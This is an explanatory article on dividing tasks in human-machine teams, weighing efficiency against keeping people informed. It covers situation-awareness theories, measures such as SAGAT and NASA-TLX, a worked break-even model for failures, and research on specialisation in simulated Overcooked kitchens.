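# Efficiency versus awareness in human-machine teams: dividing tasks while keeping people in the loop

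## Dividing work and staying informed: the basic ideas

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated agents (robots, autopilots, software) that depend on one another to reach a common goal. *Task allocation* is the decision about which person or machine does which task. Giving each member a narrow job often makes the team faster, but it also leaves each member knowing less about the rest of the work, which matters when someone has to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have examined this tradeoff since the 1970s, at first mainly in aircraft and process plants and more recently also with AI systems.

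### A person and a robot fill orders

Suppose a person and a robot have forty orders to fill in a small warehouse. Picking an order from the shelves takes three minutes, and so does packing it. At first, each of them picks an order, carries it to the only packing bench, packs it and goes back for another. This is a *generalist team*, one in which every member does all parts of the task. Changing over between shelves and bench takes a minute per order, and waiting for the bench when it is occupied adds half a minute on average. Each order therefore takes seven and a half minutes. Each of them fills twenty orders, so the *makespan*, the time from the start of a team's first task to the end of its last, is 150 minutes.

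Now the robot only picks and the person only packs, so neither changes jobs or queues for the bench. The robot finishes picking the fortieth order after 120 minutes, and the person has packed it by minute 123. This saves twenty minutes of changing jobs and ten of queuing, less the three minutes at the start when the person has nothing to pack.

*Specialisation* means dividing work in this way, so that team members do different subtasks with little overlap. Practice brings a further gain that the calculation leaves out, because a person who packs all day gets quicker at packing. The robot gets quicker only if it learns from its runs, though its maker may be able to build a better machine for a single job. Specialisation can also be slower. If picking took five minutes and packing one, the specialists would need 201 minutes, because the packer would stand idle most of the time, while the generalists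 would need no more than 150. Researchers who work with simulated kitchens have a formula for when specialisation is faster.

The drawback is that the person and the robot each know less about the other's part of the work. Before, the person walked the aisles twenty times in an afternoon and would have noticed a shelf running low or two products in each other's bins. Now the person sees only what arrives at the bench. If there is a wrong mug in the basket, the person can tell that something is wrong in the aisles, but not whether the robot misread a label or somebody filled the bin with the wrong mugs. The robot isn't told when the items it picks turn out to be cracked.

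Then, an hour and a half in, the robot stops in the middle of an aisle with order thirty-one half picked. The person has not seen the aisles since the start and, if the arrangement is permanent, may not have picked an order for months. The person used to learn what was happening there by walking about, but now someone has to send that information as a message and someone else has to read it. *Interdependence*, the ways in which one member's work depends on another's, has increased because the packer cannot work without picked orders. *Opacity*, a team member's inability to tell what a partner is doing or will do next, has also increased. The person now has too little *team awareness*, the knowledge of each other's past, present and future actions that members need for their own work.

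### Specialisation is not autonomy

Dividing work between a person and a machine does not determine the machine's *autonomy*, which is how much it decides and does without a person's instruction or consent. A robot that only picks items may have very little autonomy if it has to stop at every shelf until a person presses a button to confirm the item. A robot can also have a great deal of autonomy when nobody specialises. For example, the person and the robot might each fill whole orders, with the robot choosing which orders to take, swapping in substitutes for missing products and cancelling what it cannot fill, all without asking.

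Autonomy in this sense is specific to an action. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022) describes it in terms of whom an agent is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do, and applies this to people as well as machines. A person who acts only on an order has low autonomy for that action, while space hardware that enters safe mode when it detects certain conditions has high autonomy for that one.

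Experimenters usually vary the *degree of automation*, which is close to autonomy. It is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting, and with how much authority. A machine might only sort incoming data, or it might recommend a decision or carry one out. If people lose track of events as the degree of automation rises, that doesn't show that dividing tasks more narrowly would by itself have the same effect. Narrower division and more automation often occur together, because a machine that takes over a whole job both removes it from the person and makes the decisions in it. That is a reason to check which of them the experimenter changed to get a given result.

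### Who has to know what

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. These are the three levels in human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) adopts. At level one, a packer sees that orders are arriving more slowly. At level two, the packer understands that the robot has moved on to the far aisle, and at level three, the packer expects the bench to run out of orders in ten minutes. A person can reach one level and still fail at the next. Researchers often check all three with a *freeze-probe test*, in which they stop a task without warning, ask participants what is going on and score the answers against the facts.

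The committee cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but the committee does not say how many studies tested for this link and did not find it.

Endsley extends the idea to teams by starting from each member's job. A team is well informed to the degree that every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. A fact that one member has does not help if the member who needs it lacks it. *Shared awareness* covers only the information that members need in common, which they must understand the same way. In the warehouse, the robot and the packer both need each order's priority and the truck's departure time, but the packer does not need the bin numbers.

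Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, start from the team as a whole. In *distributed awareness*, knowledge is spread across the team's members and devices, and no member has to hold all of it. In their example, a firefighter sees on a handheld gas analyser that a toxic gas has passed a threshold level, recognises the danger and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, takes this as a sign of trouble and orders the crew back to its vehicles. The commander acts correctly without having the meter reading. The two have different views of the scene, which need only be compatible. Stanton and colleagues worry that requiring a shared picture could draw attention to the wrong parts of the task.

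A designer who follows Endsley lists the decisions each member must make, works out what the member needs to know for each one, and checks that the member has that knowledge. A designer who follows Stanton and colleagues checks that every needed fact is held somewhere in the team and can reach whoever acts on it, and that members know where to find information they need. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare the theories in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* and add that the neighbouring member must be able to decode the messages. For example, a new commander might not understand a pause in a doorway that an experienced one would.

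The dispute has been sharp, partly because Stanton and colleagues suggest that a gas analyser can have awareness, by which they mainly mean that it holds relevant information. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, answers that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings of it. The two views differ little in practice while everything works, since neither side wants everyone to know everything, but they differ a lot when a team member drops out. The robot's log may record exactly what is in its basket, so that the knowledge is "in the team", but a person who cannot open the log still cannot finish order thirty-one. Stanton and colleagues do allow one member to make up for another's lost awareness, but only through a channel that still works. Endsley's test is stricter and seems safer for anyone who may have to take over.

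### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for aircraft control, in which a computer could direct planes without the human controller. The members of the paper's working group, specialists from Europe, North America and Japan, disagreed about what the loop was. Some writers say a driver leaves the loop by taking hands and feet off the controls, while others say it happens when the driver stops paying attention to the road.

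A person is *in the loop* if they take part in decisions and know enough to change them. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of an AI system that checks a claim for social benefits and drafts a ruling, which an employee then validates and signs. The article adds that an employee who does not understand the system, or has no authority to intervene, supervises in form only, so that employee is not in the loop despite taking part in the decision.

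A person *on the loop* watches over a machine that acts by itself. Sources differ on how much that person can do. According to datos.gob.es, the person follows the process in real time and can step in, as when a bank's system blocks a payment and an analyst reverses the block. The National Academies committee expects that when a machine works very fast or processes large volumes of data, nobody will catch an error before it happens. The person can then only limit further damage by switching the machine off or changing how it behaves from then on.

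Finally, a person who is out of the loop has no direct part in what the machine does. That is harmless if a system is only adjusting the heating of an office. The *out-of-the-loop problem* refers more specifically to people intervening more slowly or less well because automation has left them without current knowledge or practice. The National Academies' *Human-AI Team Interaction* (2022) attributes it to poor monitoring, misjudged trust, machines that give little feedback, and people's weaker engagement when the machine does more. The committee expects the worst effects from AI that completes an entire function, from collecting the data to carrying out the action.

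Experimenters study the problem by measuring how accurately and quickly a person takes over a task that automation has failed to do, which is called the *return to manual*. Merat and colleagues summarise experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to detect a change in control dynamics, and recovered less well, than pilots who had stayed in it. As of 2018, they regarded the same claim about drivers as common but not supported by concrete evidence.

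### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. She begins with designers who think operators are unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operators keep an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

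People are poorly suited to monitoring. Even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more dimensions to make them, no one can check in real time that its decisions are correct.

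Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may control the process like an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires an understanding of the plant, which people develop by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

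Automation also leaves operators knowing less about the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has no time for this and must decide with minimal information. The process is probably also misbehaving, since otherwise there would be no need to take over, so the operator should be more skilled and less loaded than average. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

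This argument about autonomy draws on other people's studies and industry cases, not an experiment. Parts of it should also apply to specialisation. People lose practice and current knowledge whenever someone else does the work, so the packer's picking skills fade whether a robot or a colleague does the picking. But the difficulty of checking a computer that decides too fast to follow applies only to machines.

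### How much awareness is enough

Having everybody know as much as possible has a drawback. Awareness adds to *workload*, the demand that a task puts on a person's attention and effort, and a busy person has little attention to spare. Bainbridge reports a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Handing work over can also leave a person better informed about what matters. Bainbridge cites pilots who reported planning further ahead in aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think.

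A fuller picture of a situation is not always better. In *State-of-Science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues cite evidence that good mental pictures tend to be sparse, because experts compress what they know. To reduce overload, the National Academies committee wants displays that fit each role, with a view of other team members' information that a person can turn on and off as needed.

The right amount of awareness depends on who may have to intervene and how soon. Bainbridge's paper contains most of what is needed to work this out. When stopping a process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it, and no one has to keep track of the plant's state in case of failure. When a failure runs its course within seconds and without warning, a person's current knowledge would not help, so the response has to be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are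 unacceptable, she advises against building the process. When there is a little more time, people can use drilled responses to gain some more. Keeping people aware is worthwhile mainly in cases like an aircraft in flight, which nobody can simply switch off and where a person may have minutes to work out what is wrong.

How much the warehouse packer needs to know about the robot's work depends on whether late orders can wait. If they can go tomorrow, the packer needs little more than a technician's telephone number. If the orders are medicines that must leave tonight, the packer needs to know what the robot has already picked and where it stopped, and needs to have picked some orders by hand recently. The National Academies committee leaves the question of how much shared awareness people need when working with AI systems to future research. It expects the answer to vary with the task and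 with whether team members have fixed assignments or can take over each other's functions.

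## How efficiency, awareness and the exchange between them are measured

To decide whether the packer should know more about the robot's work, a manager has to compare the time it takes to keep the packer informed with the time this saves, or the harm it prevents, when the robot stops. A clock can measure most of the time spent, but the benefit is harder to measure because awareness can't be observed directly and the failures that reveal it are rare.

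### Measures of efficiency

Makespan is the right measure when a truck can leave only once all forty orders are ready. It doesn't measure when the first thirty-nine were ready or how many orders contain the wrong item. A makespan from a run in which everything worked also gives no information about a run in which something breaks.

*Throughput*, the number of orders finished per hour, suits continuous work. Badly packed orders count as finished unless someone subtracts them. Factory planners often use cycle time instead, the interval between one finished product and the next. *Assembly System 4.0*, for example, presents a method for dividing assembly tasks between a worker and a robot to minimize cycle time and so maximize output.

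Throughput is also misleading when measured for only one member of a team. Suppose a better gripper lets the warehouse robot pick an order in two minutes instead of three, raising its output from twenty orders an hour to thirty. The person still needs three minutes to pack each order, so the fortieth order is ready at minute 122 instead of minute 123, and baskets pile up in front of the bench.

*Idle time* is the time a team member spends waiting. With the new gripper, the robot finishes picking at minute 80 and then stands idle for 42 minutes. The manager could keep it busy all afternoon picking tomorrow's orders, but today's truck wouldn't leave any sooner. Reducing idle time shortens the makespan only if the member uses that time for work the rest of the team is waiting for. Some idle time also helps awareness. A packer with a free minute may look up and notice that the robot hasn't moved,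 though a time study would record that minute as waste.

*Neglect tolerance*, a term from research on people who control several robots, is how long a robot can work without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If a robot works acceptably for ten minutes after two minutes of attention, one person can in principle look after six such robots, since (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. This assumes that the robots need attention in turn and that two minutes is always enough for the person to catch up. Catching up probably takes longer after a longer absence, so a robot that tolerates more neglect may also leave its operator less prepared. Neglect tolerance is closer to a measure of autonomy than of specialisation. Researchers who work with simulated kitchens measure specialisation by how much the team members' actions diverge.

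### Stopping the task to ask questions: SAGAT

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined fourteen earlier reviews, which together covered at least 477 studies, and found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Endsley's freeze-probe test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), has the most evidence behind it.

The experimenter first works out what a person in each role needs to know and writes questions about it. After three to five practice trials, the participant starts work in a simulator. At a random moment, at least three minutes in, the simulation stops and the displays go blank. The participant has up to two minutes to answer about ten to fifteen questions, then resumes work until the next freeze, three to six minutes later. Questions for the packer might be "Which aisle is the robot in?", "Is the robot behind schedule?"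 and "Will the bench run out of orders in the next ten minutes?", one for each of Endsley's three levels. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that a good question covers only what matters for the job and has a clearly right or wrong answer. The score is usually the share of correct answers at each level, but in the experiment with a robot that schedules an assembly team, it was the number of errors.

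Moens and colleagues report that Endsley checked 152 studies in which theory predicted a difference in awareness between conditions. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. But Endsley invented the test, and Moens and colleagues point out that all the evidence for its validity comes from two reviews by Endsley. Those reviews do, however, cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* reviewed 15 instruments, including SAGAT, and did not recommend any as the most suitable because they lacked high-quality evidence that their content covers what it should.

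The main objections to SAGAT are that it interrupts the task and relies on memory. Eleven studies checked whether the freezes worsened performance or workload, and none found that they did. But the questions may change what people know. Someone who has answered a question about the robot's aisle will probably watch that aisle afterward, even if the freezes are randomly timed. SAGAT also blanks the displays during questions, so a packer who would normally glance at the robot's status light gets no credit for knowing where to look. Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, so SAGAT does not seem to be just a memory test. That finding still doesn't address the view of Stanton and colleagues that knowing where to find a fact can be enough for awareness.

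Researchers often score a team's awareness by adding up its members' individual scores. If every member gets the same questions, a specialised team will score lower than a generalist team even when all its members know everything their own jobs require. Under Endsley's definition of team awareness, each role needs its own questions. The total can also hide one important gap, such as when nobody who could restart the robot knows that it has stopped.

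### Asking while the work goes on: SPAM

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. The participant gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. The question might be "Which will reach the bench first, order thirty-one or order thirty-two?" The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it took. A packer who already knows will answer at once, one who knows which screen to check will need a little longer, and one who has lost track will have to search, so the response time also reflects whether the packer knows where to find the information.

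Answering questions is extra work, however. In six of the fifteen studies Endsley examined, SPAM worsened performance or raised workload, although one study of construction work found it less intrusive than SAGAT. Participants can also put off a question until they are less busy, when they are likely to be better informed. SPAM detected the expected differences in only 64% of studies. But it doesn't require anyone to stop working, so it is an option where a freeze would be dangerous.

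### Asking people to rate themselves: SART

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their own awareness after the task, usually from 1 to 7. A typical question is "How well did you understand the situation?" The short version asks about the demand on the person's attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding (U), and combines the answers as U − (D − S). A packer who answers 5, 4 and 6 scores 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. The questions suit almost any job, cost very little to use and don't interrupt the task.

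People who rate their own awareness can't account for what they don't know they have missed. A packer who believes the robot is working in aisle three will report good awareness even if it stopped ten minutes ago. A good result can also lead people to rate their awareness too highly afterwards. Most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. In one study, people took a test in which they gave answers and rated their confidence in them, and SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy.

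Endsley concludes that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Some connection with workload is expected, since the SART formula includes demand and attention. Confidence is still worth measuring, because people who wrongly feel well informed see no reason to check. Experimenters can identify these people by comparing SART ratings with SAGAT answers.

### Watching what people do when something fails

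Experimenters can also measure awareness by causing a failure. They stop the robot without warning and record how long the packer takes to notice, whether the packer finds the right cause, and how long it takes before orders reach the bench again. This tests the return to manual operation. Researchers use a similar surprise with drone crews, a "roadblock" that no member can deal with alone. This kind of test comes closest to measuring what the manager wants to know, because recovery time is part of the harm a failure does.

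How people recover from a surprise failure is a less reliable measure of their awareness, because behaviour has other causes. A packer who knows exactly where the robot stopped may recover slowly because they have forgotten how to pick, while one who has no idea what happened may restart the robot with the first button they try. The surprise also works well only once, because after the first failure participants watch the robot more closely than anyone would in the third month of an uneventful job.

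Studies that measured both awareness and performance confirm that measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, so differences in awareness are associated with about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate. Endsley's reviews rate SAGAT more highly as a predictor, but Bakdash and colleagues have criticised them for selecting results by statistical significance, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is. A display that raises SAGAT scores may not help anyone recover faster, so an experimenter who cares about recovery should measure it directly.

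### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical question is "How mentally demanding was the task?" In the full version, participants also choose which scale in each of the fifteen possible pairs contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, divided by fifteen. Many researchers skip the weighting and simply average the six ratings.

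A low workload score is hard to interpret without a measure of awareness next to it. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. A low score may therefore go with good awareness, but a person who has stopped paying attention also reports a low workload.

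### Putting the two sides together

The most cautious approach is to report efficiency and awareness separately. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) proposes measures for eight issues, including workload, interruptions by the automation, mismatches between responsibility and authority, and mission performance. It recommends examining them together because improving one may worsen another. With separate scores, no one has to decide how much extra time a better SAGAT score justifies, but a manager has no rule for choosing between an arrangement that is faster and one that keeps people better informed.

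Narrowing the choice often requires no exchange rate. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose the warehouse has four possible arrangements for a small batch of orders. The numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Routine time (min) | Extra time after a failure (min) | Average time if 5% of batches fail | If 15% fail | If 30% fail |
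|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 60 | 50 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Specialised, with a status screen | 62 | 35 | 63.75 | 67.25 | 72.5 |
| Better informed: the person also picks some orders | 66 | 10 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 69 |
| Specialised, with a long briefing | 68 | 25 | 69.25 | 71.75 | 75.5 |

The manager can discard the briefing, because the better-informed arrangement is faster both on routine days and after a failure. The other three are non-dominated, meaning that the team can gain on one measure only by losing on the other. Plotted by routine time and recovery time, they form a curve often called a Pareto frontier.

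To choose among them, the manager needs to know how often failures happen. Let R be the routine time, F the average extra time after a failure and p the chance of a failure in one batch. With s for the specialised arrangement and i for the better-informed one, the expected times are

Specialised: Rs + p × Fs

Better informed: Ri + p × Fi

The two are equal when p × (Fs − Fi) = Ri − Rs, which gives the break-even failure rate:

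p* = (Ri − Rs) / (Fs − Fi)

The numerator is the extra time awareness adds to every batch, and the denominator is the time it saves when something fails. With the numbers in the table, p* = (66 − 60) / (50 − 10) = 6/40 = 15%. The specialised arrangement has a lower expected time than the better-informed one if fewer than 15% of batches fail, and a higher one if more do. The status screen, a compromise between the two, has the lowest expected time of all three only when the failure rate is between about 13% and 16%.

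The formula assumes that failures are equally common in both arrangements. A person who still walks the aisles might prevent some failures, for instance by noticing a mislabelled bin. If that halved the failure rate, the break-even point would fall to 6/45, or about 13%.

The result changes far more when a failure does serious harm. Suppose the orders are medicines, which still make the truck after a ten-minute recovery but miss it after a fifty-minute one, and the manager would accept 6,000 minutes (100 hours) of extra work to prevent one missed delivery. The break-even rate is then 6/6,040, about 0.1%, so staying informed is worthwhile even if only one batch in a thousand fails. Only harm that awareness can prevent affects the result. If the medicines would miss the truck whatever the packer knew, the 6,000 minutes would be added to both Fs and Fi and cancel out. Bainbridge makes this point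 about failures that are over in seconds.

Many people will refuse to equate a death with a number of minutes. They can instead set a limit, such as a chance of at most one in 10,000 that a batch arrives too late, and choose the fastest arrangement that stays within it. A limit also makes more sense than an average when a failure cannot be undone. Averages are a good guide for a team that will run hundreds of batches, because the fast ones make up for the slow ones, but a failure that burns down the warehouse leaves no later batches to make up for it.

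Often nobody knows the failure rate p. Because expected time rises linearly with p, a manager who can assign probabilities to different rates needs only their weighted average. Someone who thinks 2% and 40% are equally likely should use 21%, and therefore choose the better-informed arrangement. Even after twenty batches without a failure, a true rate of up to about 14% is consistent with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. That record is just enough to favour specialisation if the break-even rate is 15%. If the break-even rate is 0.1%, the manager would need about 3,000 batches without a failure, all under the same conditions.

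### What studies of task allocation measure

Engineers often call task allocation "function allocation". *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission team, covered 123 sources on the subject from 1983 onwards. It classed 39% of them as qualitative, meaning that they describe ways of dividing work without a metric for deciding the division. Another 24% were quantitative, 27% mixed the two, and the rest fitted none of these classes. Newer work was not noticeably more quantitative than older work. Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, while only about half used any quantitative methods.

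Research on factory robots has clearer numbers, mostly for efficiency. *Review of task allocation for human-robot collaboration in assembly* (2023), which covers 37 publications, lists cycle time, cost and quality among the things planners optimise. It also argues that the workload need not be balanced between people and robots, because robots do not tire. That is reasonable as far as fatigue goes, but a planner who follows it may give the robot more and more of the work without measuring how much awareness the person loses.

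Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the task. The results concern autonomy more than specialisation. Johnson sorted the outcomes into task performance, safety, workload, trust, and learning. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, safety by 0.30 and workload by 0.50. The safety figure is hard to interpret because accident rates were seldom available and Johnson put awareness scores and recovery from failures in the same category. Given the weak link that Bakdash and colleagues found, the improvement could be mostly in one and hardly in the other. Only two of the studies tested whether people could still do the task by hand afterwards, and none followed their skills over the long term.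 In such experiments, Fs in the break-even formula comes from people whose skills have had no time to fade, so it is probably too low.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulators. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents. Most of those studies took place in laboratories and are of limited use for predicting what happens outside them. Moens and colleagues found that, of the 25 awareness tools with a recorded setting, researchers had used 21 in simulations and 12 in real work, including some used in both.

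Most attempts to calculate a whole allocation from such measures are at an early stage. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) describes a method that uses models of the person's trust and workload to reassign tasks as work proceeds. The method's developers have tested it in simulation. The National Academies committee found a shortage of methods for comparing ways of dividing the work under both routine and unexpected conditions. A researcher who wants to use the break-even formula therefore usually has to take R, F and p from studies that used different tasks and different people.

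## Simulated kitchens: when specialists are faster than generalists

The routine time R is the easiest of these three numbers to study, because a simulator can run the same job thousands of times and change one condition at a time. In *A Normative Account of Specialization*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) did this with pairs of software agents that learned to cook. They concluded that specialists do better than generalists when bottlenecks stop two agents from doing the same subtask at once.

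The agents cooked in Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Seshia, Abbeel and Dragan, introduced Overcooked-AI in 2019 to study coordination. Two cooks move around a small grid, carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fill a bowl and take it to a serving counter. Nobody assigns them roles, and each agent chooses all its own moves in every kitchen, so autonomy stays constant and the results concern specialisation.

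### Amdahl's law with cooks instead of processors

The formula comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. Even if that part took almost no time, the sequential part would still hold everything up, as *Integrating Amdahl-like Laws and Divisible Load Theory* (2019) explains. If f is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of processors, the program runs faster by a factor of

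S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

A program that is half sequential can therefore never run more than twice as fast, however many processors it has.

Mieczkowski and colleagues replace the processors with cooks and allow for more than two kinds of work. Let N be the number of cooks and B the number who can do a particular subtask at the same time. With one pot, B is 1 for cooking. A passage that only one cook can get through is a bottleneck too. The speed-up for a subtask is

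s = min(N, B) / min(N − 1, B)

The numerator is the number of cooks who can work on the subtask at once, and the denominator is the number who could if the team had one fewer cook. For a team of two, the denominator is 1, so s for cooking is 1 with one pot and 2 with two pots.

If a subtask used to take a share f of the total time, it now takes f/s. Adding up these shares gives the team's new time as a fraction of the old one, and the total speed-up is the inverse:

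S = 1 / Σ(f/s)

Suppose a cook working alone needs ten minutes to make a soup, four at the pot and six elsewhere. If a second cook joins and both can work at the same time everywhere except at the single pot, S = 1/(0.4/1 + 0.6/2) = 1/0.7 = 1.43, and the pair makes a soup every seven minutes on average. With a second pot, S = 1/(0.4/2 + 0.6/2) = 2, and they make one every five minutes.

These times are for generalists. If the cooks specialise instead, one spends four minutes per soup at the pot and the other spends six minutes on everything else. Once under way, they finish a soup every six minutes, with either one pot or two. By this calculation, specialists are a minute faster per soup with one pot and a minute slower with two. When S is close to the number of cooks, generalists can work side by side with little loss, so specialising would gain them little.

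A third cook in the two-pot kitchen would make the team only 25% faster, whereas the second doubled its speed. Three cooks cannot all use two pots, so s is 1 for cooking and 3/2 for the rest, which gives S = 1/(0.4 + 0.6/1.5) = 1.25. *Many Hands Don't Always Make Light Work* suggests that people who put in less effort in larger groups may be responding rationally to such diminishing returns. People also seem to consider a person's effect on the team's speed when they judge each other. *People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task efficiency* (Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studied when people accept a partner's idleness.

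### A score for specialisation

To test the formula, the researchers needed to measure how far each pair had specialised. They counted how often each agent did each subtask and compared the two mixes using *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If P1 and P2 are the shares of the two agents' actions that go to each subtask, and M is the average of the two, then

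JSD = ½ Σ P1 log₂(P1/M) + ½ Σ P2 log₂(P2/M)

The score is 0 if both agents have the same mix of actions and 1 if their actions do not overlap at all. In a kitchen with only two subtasks, fetching and cooking, two agents who each spend half their actions on fetching score 0. If one only fetches and the other only cooks, they score 1.

Intermediate scores are lower than one might expect. If one agent fetches 75% of the time and cooks 25%, and the other does the reverse, the pair scores only 0.19. With a 90/10 split, the pair scores 0.53. Mieczkowski and colleagues count a pair as specialists at 0.5 or above, so in this two-subtask kitchen each agent would have to devote almost nine tenths of its actions to its own job.

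The score also doesn't reflect the order in which tasks were done. Two cooks who swapped jobs halfway through a shift would have the same overall mix of tasks and score 0, even though they had specialised at every moment. For a manager who wants people to know both jobs, that pair is very different from one that never swaps.

### What the agents learned to do

The researchers built 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans, varying the numbers of pots and other workstations and using five soup recipes. In each kitchen, they trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards for useful steps and finished soups. They repeated the training from five random seeds per kitchen and analysed the pair that earned the most reward.

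About 75% of these pairs specialised, and almost half did so nearly completely, with scores above 0.9. Pairs specialised more in kitchens with one pot, where the average score was 0.77, than in those with two, where it was 0.57. Extra bowls or serving counters had no clear effect, presumably because agents rarely had to wait for them. Narrow floor plans also encouraged specialisation. The average score was 0.86 in the kitchens with the worst spatial bottlenecks and 0.61 in those with the mildest.

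The average correlation between S and the specialisation score was −0.486. As the researchers had predicted, pairs specialised less where the formula gave generalists a larger speed-up, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 24% of the variation. The correlation ranged from −0.24 to −0.70 across the 14 floor plans and was not statistically significant in three of them.

The researchers then used S to classify pairs as specialists or generalists, and 74.2% of the classifications were correct. Calling every pair specialists would have done about as well, since about 75% of them were. However, S helped somewhat to identify generalists, which made up 46% of the pairs classified as generalists, compared with 25% of all pairs.

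Part of the problem was that the kitchens differed in size. In a follow-up, the researchers kept every kitchen at five by five squares and varied the dividers, the number of pots and the recipe, which left 140 kitchens after exclusions. The correlation strengthened to −0.667, accounting for about 44% of the variation, and S classified 90.9% of the test cases correctly. This time, always guessing "specialists" would have been right only about 58% of the time, so the improvement is real. But the published accuracy and precision exactly match one mistake in eleven cases, so the test set may have been very small.

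The number of pots again had a large effect, with scores averaging 0.68 for one pot and 0.28 for two. Among the floor plans, one with a long divider scored 0.75, while the other five scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The formula therefore seems good at separating kitchens that have a severe bottleneck from those that don't. It has been tested less on the cases in between, where a manager would most need help.

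Mieczkowski and colleagues also applied the formula to two standard tests that don't involve kitchens. In a battle simulation based on the game StarCraft, any number of agents can do the same thing at once, while a set of simpler movement tasks has bottlenecks that fit only one agent at a time. In both tests, the agents specialised to a degree close to what the formula predicted.

### Specialising because it is easier to learn

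The correlations describe what agents learned to do, which may not be the fastest way to cook. A third kitchen experiment tested this by making the grid larger without changing the best strategy, which for three-onion soup was for both agents to be generalists. The average specialisation score rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while the average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7.

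A larger grid has more possible situations, and a generalist has to learn what to do in all of them. An agent that only carries onions from the pile to the pot needs just one route. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialisation may reduce the effort of learning. When they added only space that the agents could not enter, rewards still tended to fall, but specialisation did not rise consistently. The need to explore more floor therefore probably matters too.

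This also helps explain why three quarters of the pairs in the first experiment were specialists. When all kitchens were small, the share of generalists rose from 25% to 42%. If software agents work out their own division of labour, the result is therefore not necessarily efficient. If S is close to the number of agents and they still specialise, the training may have stopped at a strategy that was merely easy to find.

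People might specialise for the same reason. A new employee can learn to pack in a morning but may need weeks to learn the whole warehouse. In a short job, the time saved on training could outweigh what the team loses by specialising, but S doesn't include training time.

### Pairs of people, and getting the timing right

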